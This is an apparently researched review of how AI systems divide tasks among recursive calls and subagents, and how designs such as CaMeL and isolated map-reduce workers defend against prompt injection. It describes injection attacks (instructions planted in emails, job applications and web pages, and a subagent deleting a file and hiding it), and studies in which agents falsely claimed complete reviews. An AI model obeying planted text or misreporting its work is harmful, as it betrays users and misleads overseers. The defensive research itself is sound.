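*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* compares what different ways of managing a limited window can achieve. If each call has room for *S* tokens, a model that writes all its reasoning in one growing text runs out of room after about *S* steps. A model that repeatedly summarises its notes can work for much longer, but only on problems whose notes fit in about *S* tokens at any moment. The paper proves that recursive calls to a fixed depth can do no more than summarising can. The earlier result about exponentially long computations relies on unlimited depth.

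The proof breaks a long computation into questions about single moments. To find which symbol is at a given place after step one trillion, a call can make further calls to find the symbols at nearby places one step earlier, and those calls can do the same. Besides the input, each call needs only enough notes to name a step and a place, about 40 binary digits each, rather than a record of the trillion steps.

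In the worst case, though, the tree may be as deep as the number of steps. The number of questions can also grow enormously unless the system stores and reuses replies. A more elaborate system of models and tools cannot, in principle, do better under the same limits on context window and depth.

The theorem assumes that each call has room for the whole input, so it does not explain how a recursive language model can handle eight million tokens by storing them outside its context window. The theorem applies to short inputs that need long reasoning, while the benchmarks mostly test long inputs.

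In the experiments, a model with about 3 billion parameters learned to solve logic puzzles by trying a value for one unknown, calling itself on the simpler puzzle, and trying the opposite value if that failed. After training only on easier puzzles, it got 64 per cent of the hard ones right. Much larger models without this training got between 46 and 53 per cent, and guessing would get 50. Each call was separate from the others' reasoning but received a copy of the original puzzle.

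In a second experiment, three small models of the same size learned from the same analyses of Go positions on a four-by-four board. All three named the winner correctly at least 96 per cent of the time. The recursive model both named the winner and gave a valid proof 96.9 per cent of the time, compared with 90.6 per cent for a model that could erase and summarise its notes and 81.6 per cent for one that kept all its reasoning in view. This matters for oversight because a correct answer can come with reasoning that doesn't support it.

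### When seeing less improves learning

Hiding the rest of a problem from an executor can also change what a model learns. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models to evaluate expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit of every result. Doubling 2 gives 4, squaring 4 gives 16, which becomes 6, and adding 1 gives 7. One model had the full record of every step in its context, while the other started with a fresh context for each subproblem and received only the results of its own calls.

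Both models were almost perfect on new expressions like those in training, although the recursive model needed fewer examples to reach that accuracy. On longer calculations, the recursive model was much more accurate. The longest records in training had 595 tokens. On records 1.5 to 2 times that length, the recursive model was right 99.6 per cent of the time and the full-record model 14.2 per cent. The recursive model's accuracy fell gradually to 92.4 per cent at three to five times the training length. It then fell more sharply, to 76.4 per cent, on records more than five times that length, where some single subproblems were also longer than any in training. The full-record model scored 9.7 per cent on those records.

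To find out what had gone wrong, Yang and colleagues planted misleading clues in the training records. In one training set, a value from deep inside each calculation always equalled the final answer, but in the test set it no longer did. The full-record model gave that value as its answer 92.7 per cent of the time and was right 7 per cent of the time. The recursive model, which could not see the value when it worked out the answer, was right 87.3 per cent of the time.

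If an executor sees the same text in two situations, nothing outside that text can make its answer differ. Security amplification relies on this when it keeps a persuasive paragraph away from most of the tree. But misleading text inside an executor's own subproblem can still affect its answer, and these experiments used no inputs chosen to attack the model. The expressions also divide perfectly into self-contained parts, which few questions about a safety report would do.

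### How these systems differ from meta-execution

Recursive language models look similar to meta-execution because their controllers can work with text they have not read. The table compares the original version with Christiano's design.

| Property | Meta-execution | Recursive language models |
|---|---|---|
| Referring to unread text | Pointers to short messages | Variables that code can search and cut anywhere |
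| Changing stored data | Never | Code can overwrite variables |
| What the controller may read | A few short messages | Any part of the input, a little at a time |
| What an executor may read | A few short messages | Up to about 500,000 characters per call |
| Budget | Each executor receives part of its parent's | No shared limit on calls or cost |
| Depth | As deep as the budget allows | Zero to three in the main experiments |

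The biggest difference is what the processes may see. A recursive language model shortens printed output to save space in the controller's window, but the controller can print the next passage on its next turn. In the festival query, the controller read raw text from the documents at the first step. The instructions also encourage it to send large pieces to executors. At roughly one bit per letter, a call of 500,000 characters carries about 5,000 times the 100 bits at which Christiano feels unsafe. Both the controller and the executors are therefore high-bandwidth overseers. Their benchmark scores measure whether they can find and combine information in ordinary documents, not whether they would resist a document written to manipulate them.

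The two designs also use references differently. Meta-execution leaves every judgement about content to executors, while a recursive language model can search millions of words with one line of code and no model calls. This takes far less compute, but anyone who can guess the keywords can write a passage that the search will return to the controller.

Python strings cannot be changed in place, so the original prompt normally stays intact, but code can replace any variable with a faulty version. The controller therefore has to keep track of its own changes, which is unnecessary in meta-execution. Executors at depth 1 come closer to following Christiano's rule because they cannot change the controller's variables and affect the rest of the system only through their replies.

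Limits on cost are much weaker than in meta-execution. If each turn adds 2,000 tokens to a window of 272,000, the controller has at most 136 turns, but each turn can start any number of calls. Zhang and colleagues leave runaway costs to future work. Alizadeh and colleagues' experiments allowed at most 30 steps of up to ten minutes each. This limits time but not spending, unlike the shared limit in *Harness as a Language*.

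Another remedy is to stop the controller from writing arbitrary programs. Roy, Ji and Tutunov (2026), in *The Y-Combinator for LLMs*, built the tree from a small library of tested operations and called a model only on the pieces at the bottom, whose size they limited. They prove that the process always ends, and they can calculate its maximum cost in advance. Their version beat the standard one in 29 of 36 comparisons across nine models and four tasks, and ran up to 4.1 times as fast. However, it is less able to devise new ways of dividing an unfamiliar task.

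Meta-execution also depends on much deeper trees. Finding the smallest of a million numbers took about 20 levels of executors, each with very little to do. The main experiments on recursive language models stopped at three levels. The models that got worse with depth had to write code and manage a Python session at each level. Meta-execution's executors would have simpler jobs, so those failures do not show that the executors would fail. But nobody has tested language models on open-ended questions in trees that deep, with each executor seeing so little.

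## Measured costs of dividing a task

Researchers have also measured the effects of people or models dividing ordinary work in simpler ways than meta-execution does. The tasks included programming puzzles, chat transcripts, web searches and reviews of large sets of files. Division improved some of the work and ruined some, and in several cases the records show where the loss occurred.

### Programming in ten-minute turns

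*Solving Math Problems by Relay*, by Goldhaber and Evans, describes Ought's Relay Game, which ran from September to November 2018. Players worked on problems from Project Euler, mathematical puzzles that usually take a short program to solve. Each player had ten minutes, then left code and notes for someone who had seen none of the earlier work.

The 103 volunteers spent a combined 48 hours on 40 problems and solved four. At ten minutes a turn, that is 288 turns, or about seven per problem. One bug remained after a chain of 41 players, who had almost seven hours in total.

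Goldhaber and Evans concluded that people could solve some problems by relay, but less efficiently than one person working alone. The solo times were estimates, so the comparison is rough. The average problem received only 72 minutes of work, which may be too little for a hard puzzle even without interruptions. The 36 failures therefore don't measure how much handing work over reduces success.

One player sometimes started a turn with a ten-page document that listed everything others had tried but gave no clear next step. A few times, reading it took the whole ten minutes. The same player got furthest when somebody had already separated out a piece that made sense alone. For example, one problem needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime, which a newcomer could write in ten minutes without understanding the rest. Bugs were harder to hand over because finding one often requires understanding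 both the problem and the code.

The experiment was exploratory, and Goldhaber and Evans drew only weak conclusions from it. They couldn't tell whether the groups struggled because of the problems, the mix of players or the software. A relay also differs from a delegation tree because each player takes over the whole unfinished job and has to decide what to do next. Goldhaber later recommended deciding first what each piece of work should return to the person who requested it, which would make a relay more like a tree.

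### Subtasks that left out the question

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, studied whether people and an AI could do better together than either could alone. They collected 1,886 questions from nine sources, and 420 people answered them without the researchers' assistance. In the delegation test, 59 people worked on 191 questions on which the model, GPT-5-mini, was least confident.

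GPT-5-mini divided each question into subtasks, answered them and rated its confidence in each answer. A person had to answer any subtask for which its confidence was below 0.8. People could also comment on the other answers or replace them. GPT-5-mini then combined everything into a final answer. The average question had about nine subtasks, and people had to answer fewer than two of them.

The researchers set aside some of the questions to tune their methods and tested them on the rest. The table gives the number of correct answers, counting the majority answer where several people worked on the same question.

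| Type of question | Questions | People alone | GPT-5-mini alone | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chains of facts to look up | 20 | 9 | 6 | 11 |
| Comprehension of long stories | 16 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Very hard specialist questions | 11 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Logic and language puzzles | 46 | 13 | 12 | 12 |
| Graduate-level science | 12 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Detecting deception | 17 | 9 | 14 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 43 | 46 | 36 |

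The chains of facts suited delegation best. For example, a question might ask which politician joined a council in the year that two other events happened, and each event can be looked up separately. People answered nearly half of these subtasks, but delegation beat people working alone by only two questions. On the stories, delegation beat people by four questions but only matched the model. People answered only one in 200 of the story subtasks, so the result doesn't show that dividing the work helped the model.

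All 17 deception questions went wrong. Each included a conversation or a record of an AI agent's actions, and asked whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. In one conversation, an AI tutor secretly tried to make a user click on a malicious link. GPT-5-mini divided this question into ten subtasks about gardening, such as removing weeds, choosing ground cover and keeping cats away. None covered whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. In another case, an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account. The model produced 14 subtasks on topics such as spreadsheet columns and checking payments, and confidently answered all of them itself.

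The subtasks were to describe the material in general rather than to find what the user wanted to know about it. The participants could read the original question, but no subtask required them to answer it. Missing knowledge can't explain the failure either, since the same model got 14 of the 17 right when it answered directly.

A score of 0 out of 17 on a yes-or-no question is odd, because about a third of the transcripts in the full collections showed honest behaviour, and always answering "not suspicious" would probably have scored a few points. Some of the combined answers may have discussed gardening or spreadsheets without saying yes or no.

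Without the deception questions, delegation got 36 of 105 right, people got 34 and the model got 32. Those differences are too small to favour any method. The large drop on science questions is also hard to interpret. Xu and colleagues attribute the drop to the participants' lack of expertise, but similar people had answered half of those questions correctly without delegation. In that collection, the correct option was always listed first, which may have helped people who were guessing.

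Some of the logic puzzles failed for a clearer reason: no subtask included solving the puzzle. GPT-5-mini translated each character's statement into formal logic and gave every translation a confidence of 1.00, but the only difficult step, solving the resulting puzzle, was left to the final call that combined the answers.

### Stating the purpose of every subtask

Xu and colleagues suggested adapting the instructions to the type of task. To detect deception, subtasks could check whether the assistant's behaviour in each part of a conversation fits its stated goal. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tried a more general remedy, in which Gemini stated the overall objective before dividing a question and explained how each subtask served it. Gemini could divide unresolved subtasks again, and a person reviewed its final answer.

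The study used 3,957 questions from eight collections. At least three people answered each question with the subtasks, and at least three answered it without them. Each group's verdict was its most common answer, and accuracy was 62.5 per cent without assistance and 64.5 per cent with subtasks. In a collection of AI agents' plans, the assisted groups judged 84.9 per cent of the detailed unsafe plans correctly, so they had received the question of safety, unlike the question about the gardening tutor.

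Assistance raised overall accuracy slightly but made groups worse at catching the model's errors, which matters for oversight. Gemini alone got about 366 of every thousand questions wrong. Unassisted groups answered 132 of those correctly, but assisted groups only 80. On the questions Gemini got right, assisted groups gave about 73 more correct answers per thousand than unassisted ones. Assisted groups agreed with the model more often whether it was right or wrong, and agreeing with a correct answer doesn't prevent a mistake. On the unsafe plans, unassisted groups had scored 89.7 per cent.

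The subtasks may have left people too little to do. In the largest collection, which tests cultural knowledge, Gemini had already filled in 96 per cent of the answers. In 86.5 per cent of sessions, people had no blanks to complete and could just approve what they saw. This weakness lies in how this system divided the work, and dividing the same questions differently might avoid it.

Shi and colleagues treat these comparisons as observational because they recruited people for the two conditions in separate studies and have no record of random assignment. They also didn't test the same questions without the stated objectives, so the better instructions may not be the reason for the better results.

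### Information lost between agents

*Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) used tasks that were very easy to divide. Each request asked for up to five unrelated facts, such as the release years of five titles. Either one model searched the web for all of them, or a controller gave each one to an executor, a fresh copy of the same model that could search. The controller couldn't search and received only the executors' final answers.

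The experiment tested four models on books, Nobel laureates' ages, countries' economic growth and product launches. Half of the conditions used older facts that a model might remember from training, and the other half used facts from after its training data ended. The table gives the average share of facts that were correct.

| Method | Older facts | Newer facts |
|---|---|---|
| One model without search | 53% | 1% |
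| One model with search | 77% | 75% |
| Controller must delegate | 77% | 66% |
| Controller may delegate or answer from memory | 74% | 64% |

Across the 32 combinations of model, subject and period, compulsory delegation did worse than one searching model in 21, better in ten and the same in one. The effect varied widely between models. On economic growth in 2025, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 89 per cent to 35 per cent when it had to delegate. Qwen3-30B, a small model, did better with compulsory delegation in six of eight conditions, by up to 25 percentage points.

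Some of the errors began in the controller's questions. The requests listed book titles without saying that they were books, and controllers often added their own assumptions about what kind of work each title was. One request included *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez. GPT-5 asked its executor when the band Lord Huron had released the song "The Night We Met". The executor correctly answered 2015, which did not help the user. When GPT-5 had to delegate and specified what kind of work a title was, it was right 93 per cent of the time for older books and 6 per cent of the time for new ones.

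A model that searches for itself can make the same mistake, but it has both the search results and the original request in its context. An executor that receives only a question about a song has no reason to look for a novel. Even strong evidence may not correct the error. GPT-5 described another new novel, *The Calamity Club*, as a film. The correct book appeared three times in its executor's search results, but the executor still guessed 1913, and the controller accepted that answer.

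Other errors began in the executors' replies. If a website blocked a page, a model working alone saw the error and could try another source. An executor saw the same error but often didn't mention it in its reply, so the controller might send another executor to the same website. On facts for which a page had been blocked, single models were right 73 per cent of the time, and models required to delegate were right 54 per cent of the time. The missing error messages may not explain the whole gap, because the two groups may have encountered blocked pages on different questions.

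The search limits may also have contributed. For four countries, a single model could make eight searches and divide them as it liked, perhaps using five on a difficult country. Each executor could make only two searches. The controller could send more executors, so the total allowance was larger, but each new executor started from scratch.

Stojanovska and colleagues then told executors to report any page they couldn't open. On the 2025 growth figures, GPT-5's accuracy with compulsory delegation rose from 35 to 44 per cent, which recovered about a sixth of the accuracy it had lost. With the same instruction, the accuracy of the open model gpt-oss-120b fell from 73 to 64 per cent. Passing on everything an executor had seen would preserve the missing information but fill the controller's context window, which delegation was meant to prevent.

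The test favoured single models in one respect. Each request involved at most five facts, so a single model probably seldom had to read enough for its accuracy to suffer, and avoiding that loss is the main advantage of delegation. Some of the sets were also small, with 12 requests about recent Nobel prizes and 20 about new books.

### More files read, fewer gaps admitted

When a task involves hundreds of files, delegation can increase how much of the material gets read. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested agents on five review tasks with between 100 and 519 files each. The tasks included a security audit and reviews of a collection of mathematical proofs and a software team's list of planned work. Every set of files fitted in the models' context windows and contained one to four planted defects.

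Six models, three from Anthropic and three from OpenAI, did each task 20 times with an instruction to use executors and 20 times with an instruction not to, for 1,200 runs in total. A program checked which text had reached the controller or any executor, and counted a file as covered if that text included even one line unique to the file.

Required delegation raised the average share of files covered from 86.9 to 97.3 per cent, and the share of lines read from 67 to 87.3 per cent. With the extra reading, the agents reported 69.6 per cent of the planted defects instead of 49.9 per cent. The single agents had room for all the material, so they must have stopped reading early. With delegation, each of several agents had less to read before it stopped.

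The reports could still be misleading. Another model compared each final report with the list of files the agents had covered. These counts, out of 600 runs per condition, are calculated from the published percentages.

| Result | Delegation prohibited | Delegation required |
|---|---|---|
| Covered every file | 258 | 405 |
| Missed files and admitted it | 66 | 12 |
| Missed files and did not mention it | 69 | 85 |
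| Missed files and claimed a complete review | 207 | 98 |

Smyth and colleagues call the last two outcomes misleading. With delegation, the misleading share of incomplete reviews rose from 80.7 to 93.8 per cent, but the misleading share of all runs fell from 46 to 30.5 per cent because far fewer reviews were incomplete. A user would therefore see fewer misleading reports, but also fewer warnings of gaps. If the user set aside every report that admitted a gap, 52 per cent of the rest would be misleading without delegation and 31 per cent with it.

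The rise from 80.7 to 93.8 per cent doesn't show that delegation makes agents less honest, because delegation also changed which reviews remained incomplete, and the gaps in those reviews may have been harder for the controller to notice. Some of the groups are also tiny. Claude Opus 5 left only six reviews incomplete when it delegated, five of them misleading. The three OpenAI models rarely admitted a gap, whether or not they delegated.

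An agent working alone has a record in its context of every file it opened, but a controller that delegates may have only summaries, so it is less able to tell what its executors have read. Smyth and colleagues cite Anthropic's documentation, which acknowledges that Opus 5 can pass on executors' claims without checking them. The counts don't show how often an executor misled the controller and how often the controller misreported what it knew.

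In a separate set of 1,140 runs, agents could choose whether to delegate. Those that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2 per cent of the planted defects, compared with 32.4 per cent for agents that had covered every file. All these results come from five tasks that the researchers designed to be demanding, mostly by testing drafts on Claude Opus, so the rates may be lower in everyday work.

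### Tasks that survive division

Dividing a task worked best when someone could list the parts before understanding the whole. A folder lists its files, and a question about a chain of events includes most of the facts to look up. The answers are also easy to combine, because a defect in one file is usually a defect whatever the other files contain. Division worked worst on questions about how the parts fit together. No single gardening tip shows that a tutor is steering a user towards a malicious link, and translating each clue in a logic puzzle doesn't solve the puzzle. Wei Dai's translation example has the same difficulty.

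Delegation can still lose accuracy when the parts of a task are independent. It did with the book titles, because the questions and replies didn't include everything the other agent needed. A model that sees five titles together might guess that they are all books, but an executor that sees only one can't make that guess, so the controller has to make it first.

The deception result was mainly a failure of instructions. A subtask asking whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously might have prevented it, but answering it would have required reading the whole conversation, so the central judgement would no longer be divided. Asking about each section separately would keep the work divided and might expose the malicious link, since one section contains it. But it might miss an assistant in another transcript that gradually steered the conversation towards a researcher's email address, if each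 step looked innocent alone. Ought's claim trees had a similar weakness, because judges who saw single steps often overlooked evidence missing from the argument.

In the web searches, better instructions recovered only a little of the loss for one model and made another model's results worse. This is partly because whoever writes an instruction has to know what to include. A rule against making assumptions would have prevented the question about the song, but it would also have removed useful hints. In another request, the controller correctly named Kristen Ashley as the author of *Sebring*, which helped the executor find the right book. The controller can't tell good hints from bad ones when it doesn't recognise the title. This would be a greater problem for a low-bandwidth overseer, who has to write questions about material that nobody might read as a whole.

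Agents that worked alone also produced misleading reviews, so dividing the work can't be the original cause. Better records could remove part of this problem without changing how the agents divide the work. The researchers' program could determine from the logs which files had appeared, and a controller given that list wouldn't have to rely on what executors said they had read. However, the list wouldn't show whether an executor had understood a file.

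None of these experiments changed only who wrote the subtasks while keeping the task, the workers and the total effort the same. That comparison would show how much of the lost performance comes from dividing the task badly rather than from dividing it at all. The closest evidence comes from recursive language models, which solved many more long problems when people gave them detailed advice on how to divide the work. The people who wrote that advice knew what kinds of problem to expect, but a controller facing an unfamiliar task may not.

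## Keeping hostile text away from the controller

The agents in these experiments lost accuracy mostly on documents that nobody had written to mislead them. Agents that read email and web pages may also encounter deliberately misleading text, because almost anyone can send them an email or publish a page.

Prompt injection is an attack that places instructions in text an AI agent will read, in order to take control of the agent. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarise the day's email, and one message might contain an instruction to forward the others to a stranger. A language model receives the request and the email as a single stream of text, and no known method makes it reliably follow the request while treating the email only as material to summarise. If the model can send messages or make payments, a stranger's email can trigger those actions.

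Training has made models more resistant to planted instructions, but not immune. *Bounded Agents* (2026) cites a test of 272,000 attacks in which all 13 leading models sometimes obeyed them, with success rates between 0.5 and 8.5 per cent. Even at 0.5 per cent, an attacker who can make 139 independent attempts has an even chance of succeeding at least once. Some developers therefore assume that a model that reads hostile text may obey it. They use reading by reference, which meta-execution does with pointers, to keep that text away from any model that can act.

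### A planner that handles only labels

Simon Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting an assistant into two models. The planning model has tools and takes instructions from the user, but never sees untrusted text. The reading model sees the untrusted text but has no tools. An ordinary program passes material between them:

1. The user asks for a summary of the latest email, and the program gives this request to the planning model.
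2. The planning model asks for the email. The program fetches it, stores it under a label such as $VAR1, and reports only the label.
3. The planning model asks for a summary of $VAR1. The program gives the full text to the reading model.
4. The program stores the summary as $VAR2 and tells the planning model that it is ready.
5. The planning model asks the program to show $VAR2 to the user, and the program fills in the text.

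The planning model is the controller here. It can never open a pointer, unlike an executor in meta-execution, which may open one when it needs to. The controller may see the reading model's answers only if the program can check them, such as a choice from a fixed list of categories. The reading model is not shielded from hostile text. It reads the whole email at once and may well follow instructions in it, but it can only return text.

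Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and the protection fails if a single programming mistake lets untrusted text reach the planning model. Planted text could also turn the final summary into an attempt to trick the user who reads it.

### Tracking where each value came from

A planted instruction can do harm without adding any action to the plan. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, using the email address in the meeting notes. The planning model correctly decides to look up the address and send the document. If an attacker has tampered with the notes, the reading model may return the attacker's address, and the program will send the document there. As *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) explains, separating the two models protects the choice of actions but not necessarily the data those actions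 use.

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), adds a record of where each piece of data came from. Willison (2025) describes how it works in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. The planning model turns the user's request into a complete program before any model reads the untrusted text. An interpreter runs this program and tags every value with its sources and with who may read it. Anything calculated from an untrusted value is also untrusted. Before each action, the interpreter checks the tags against a security policy. For example, if Bob's address came from untrusted notes, the interpreter can ask for approval before sending anything to it, unless the user already trusts that address.

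Tags can also block legitimate work. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyses an assistant that reads a user's private notes and an outsider's email, then drafts a reply to the outsider. With two models and no tags, planted text in the email can make the reply reveal the notes. Adding tags makes the assistant provably secure in this example, whatever the reading model does. The draft counts as private because one of its sources is private, so the interpreter never sends it, even when it is harmless.

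Users also have to write the policies and keep them up to date, and people asked for approval too often tend to approve everything. The tags must be accurate too, and *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal treatment of the same kind of tracking, reports gaps in CaMeL's defences. A related weakness affects many agents that mix trusted and untrusted data. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested defences that stopped almost all planted instructions, but planted text that passed for trusted data, such as a message sender's name, still succeeded up to 50 per cent of the time.

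### Two hundred job applications

When a task consists of asking the same questions about many documents, a simpler design may be enough. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes a map-reduce pattern in which isolated workers each read one document, and a program or another model combines their answers. If a model combines them, the system must first ensure that the answers can't carry instructions, for example by accepting only numbers.

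One of their cases is choosing among job applications. Suppose a company receives 200 applications and wants a shortlist of ten. A model writes the criteria from the job advertisement before any worker starts reading. Each worker then reads one application and returns the candidate's years of experience, from 0 to 40, and a yes or no on whether they have a degree and have worked in the industry. An ordinary program checks the format, awards points by a fixed rule and picks the top ten. One application contains hidden instructions to put that candidate first and reject everyone who has worked for a certain firm.

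| Design | What the planted text can change | What it cannot change |
|---|---|---|
| One model reads all 200 applications | Every score, the ranking, and any action the model can take | Nothing is out of reach |
| Isolated workers write free text, which another model reads | Its own worker's report and, through that report, the ranking and the other model's actions | The other workers' reports |
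| Isolated workers fill in a fixed form, which a program ranks | Its own candidate's record and points | The other records, the scoring rule and the company's other systems |

In the last design, a record has 41 × 2 × 2 = 164 possible values, so a worker that obeys the planted text can pass on only about 7 bits of information. It can report 40 years' experience, a degree and work in the industry, which will probably put the candidate on the shortlist, but the candidate could have done about as well by lying on the application. The attack still pushes whoever would have come tenth off the shortlist, and ten applicants who all did this could fill it.

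The form also limits what the company can learn, because a candidate gets no credit for an unusual but relevant background unless someone chose that criterion in advance. If the company then asks a model to read the ten best applications and summarise their strengths, planted text can reach that model directly. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest first writing a template, such as a sentence comparing two candidates' years of experience, and having a program fill the gaps with workers' answers, though those answers may still be false.

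*L3M* (2026) describes an even narrower form for an agent that sorts bug reports. A fresh subagent without permissions reads each report, and a program turns its reply into one of three words. Planted text that takes over the subagent can change only which word comes back. This protection is lost if the main agent also opens the report.

### Secure agents in an insecure tree

In a delegation tree, untrusted text can also travel from one agent to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built trees in which a controller gives subtasks to specialised subagents and every agent runs CaMeL. In one example, a user asked the controller to send a colleague a summary of job applicants' details. One subagent could read a database containing a planted instruction, and another could send messages. The controller and the database agent handled the data by reference, so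 their plans didn't change. But the controller's program put the summary into its request to the messaging agent. That agent treated the whole request as its user's instructions, so its planning model read the planted text, and the agent also sent the details to an outside address.

Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that this is a general problem. If one agent in a tree can read an untrusted source, and agents can use results in their requests to one another, some user request will let untrusted text shape an agent's plan, even if every agent is secure on its own.

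Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, divides each request into written instructions and labelled values. The receiving planner can use the values but not read them, and the interpreter rejects the request if the instructions depend on anything a tool returned. This rule is stricter than meta-execution's, which lets an executor that has opened a pointer write anything in its next message.

To test it, the researchers divided the tools in AgentDojo among subagents. AgentDojo is a standard set of office, banking, messaging and travel tasks with planted instructions. The table shows how often attacks succeeded in 949 cases per model and design.

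| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0% |

The 0.2 per cent corresponds to about nine successful attacks. In all of them, untrusted text had moved from one agent's data into another's instructions. Two older models account for most of the average improvement. The attacks were fixed in advance, so their zero success rate against GPT-5.5 without CaMeL doesn't show that the model would resist an attacker who kept trying.

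The protection makes agents less useful. On AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks, running CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models. Most of the loss therefore came from CaMeL's restrictions on each agent, such as having to plan before seeing the data, and little came from keeping instructions and data apart between agents.

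In *Authority Is Not a String*, Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026) lost much less by letting coding agents read hostile text and limiting what each one could do afterwards. Before any agent opens a file, a model uses the user's request and the file names to predict which permissions the task needs. Each subagent then receives only the permissions for its own subtask. One that runs tests can't edit the source code, even if the test output contains an instruction to do so. Agents carried out the planted action in 3 of 75 runs, compared with 33 to 47 under three other permission schemes. They completed 68 of 75 repairs, compared with 68 to 72 under the other schemes. These permissions can't stop an agent from misusing access its job requires. For example, planted text could still lead the agent that edits the code to add a fault.

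### Tasks that let the text decide

Testing a defence only against fixed attacks can make it look stronger than it is. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to revise each attack over six rounds, told only which attempts had worked. Against a filter protecting GPT-4o-mini, the attacks' success rate rose from zero to 28 per cent. CaMeL was the most effective of the ten defences overall, but on four of the five models it also reduced performance on ordinary tasks more than any other defence. Another system, DRIFT, lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's success on those tasks from 70.2 to 45.6 per cent.

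Attacks worked best when the user left the choice of action to the text, for example by asking the agent to do everything on a to-do list at a web address. Without a defence, the fixed attack succeeded against GPT-4o-mini on 87.5 per cent of such requests, compared with 63.9 and 43.3 per cent for two types of more specific request. A planner that must finish its plan before the list is read can't determine which actions to include.

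Meta-execution's standard question, what an agent should do with an input, is a request of this kind. CaMeL's guarantee depends on settling the possible actions before examining the input, so it doesn't apply to a system that examines the input to form its plan.

*Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) describes a compromise for tasks such as debugging, where each step depends on what the last one revealed. One agent reads the untrusted text but can't carry out privileged actions. It sends short hints to a second agent, which can carry out those actions but learns about the text only through the hints. The reading agent sees what the acting agent has done so far, so each hint needs to contain only what the acting agent lacks for its next step. A program cuts or blocks hints that exceed a length limit, and a detector screens the rest. Hu and colleagues report that the agents remained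 useful and resisted the attacks in their tests.

The design relies on the observation that attacks on the strongest models tend to need long texts. Christiano made a similar assumption about small questions, but a 100-letter hint would carry about as much information as he considers unsafe. Short hints can also add up to a long message if the acting agent remembers them.

Google has built a related separation into Chrome. The planning model still reads web pages, but another model, the User Alignment Critic, can veto actions that don't fit the user's goal. According to SecurityWeek, the critic receives only metadata about each proposed action and no unfiltered web content.

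### Recursion without isolation

Calling more copies of a model doesn't isolate any of them from hostile text. In Zhang and colleagues' recursive language models, for example, the controller can "peek into" the prompt at any time. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes subagents with full access to files and a command line, so a subagent that follows planted instructions could act on them immediately.

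Adding a second reader may not help either. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) describes a run in which a user asked for advice from a web page that also contained an instruction to delete a file. One subagent fetched the page and deleted the file. Another, assigned to check the first one's work, fetched the page, confirmed that it contained the advice and carried out the same deletion. The controller accepted both reports and told the user nothing about the file. This is only one run, but the two subagents used the same model and failed in the same way, which is consistent with the argument against relying on votes.

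No published experiment appears to have planted hostile instructions in the input of a recursive language model while it did a user's task. The closest is *Recursive language models for jailbreak detection* (Shavit, 2026), which used such a model to detect attacks. The system cuts a text into overlapping pieces, asks a worker about each piece, and combines the findings to catch attacks spread over several pieces. With GPT-5.2 as the worker, it caught 98 per cent of attacks, while GPT-5.2 alone caught 59.57 per cent. The comparison is uncertain because the figures for GPT-5.2 alone are inconsistent. They include some false alarms but also a precision of 100 per cent, which would mean there were none. The paper didn't test attackers who adapt to the detector, and the workers only had to recognise hostile text, not do useful work after reading it.

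### Containing an attack or making it harder to find

Christiano wanted each round of amplification to multiply the work needed to find an attack. The tested systems mostly limit what a successful attack can affect. Adding more planners above the worker that reads the hostile job application doesn't make that worker harder to fool. Multi-CaMeL blocks one route between agents, and its rule works the same way at any tree depth.

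The published success rates can't show whether each added level multiplies the difficulty of an attack, because they measure how often particular attacks work. A test of security amplification would have the same attackers target trees with one, two and three levels and record how many attempts they needed to break each. Ma and colleagues' method of revising attacks could provide such counts, but they used it to compare defences and models, not trees of different depths.

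Limits on actions don't protect an overseer when the harmful outcome is the answer itself. The inspector of the chemical plant only has to accept or reject it. If page 900 of the safety argument persuades a worker that a faulty valve is sound, the worker's "yes" fits the permitted format, and a program will pass it up the tree. CaMeL would correctly tag the answer as untrusted, but everything in the document is untrusted, so an inspector who ignored such answers could never reach a verdict.

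Isolating documents helps most when their authors have conflicting interests. Job applicants compete with one another, so isolation takes away a real advantage by preventing one applicant's hidden text from lowering the others' scores. The plant's owner, by contrast, wrote the whole safety argument and could hide text on every page. Even isolated workers would then all be reading the same attacker's material, and they would need evidence from someone else, such as an independent inspector's measurements, to contradict it.

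*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) argues that prompt injection is becoming more a problem of judgement than of separating data from instructions. Oversight has always required that judgement, because an overseer has to decide whether to believe untrusted text. Meta-execution is meant to protect the overseer's judgement by dividing a persuasive paragraph so finely that no executor reads all of it. The dual-model and map-reduce designs let one model read the whole document, so their results don't test that idea.
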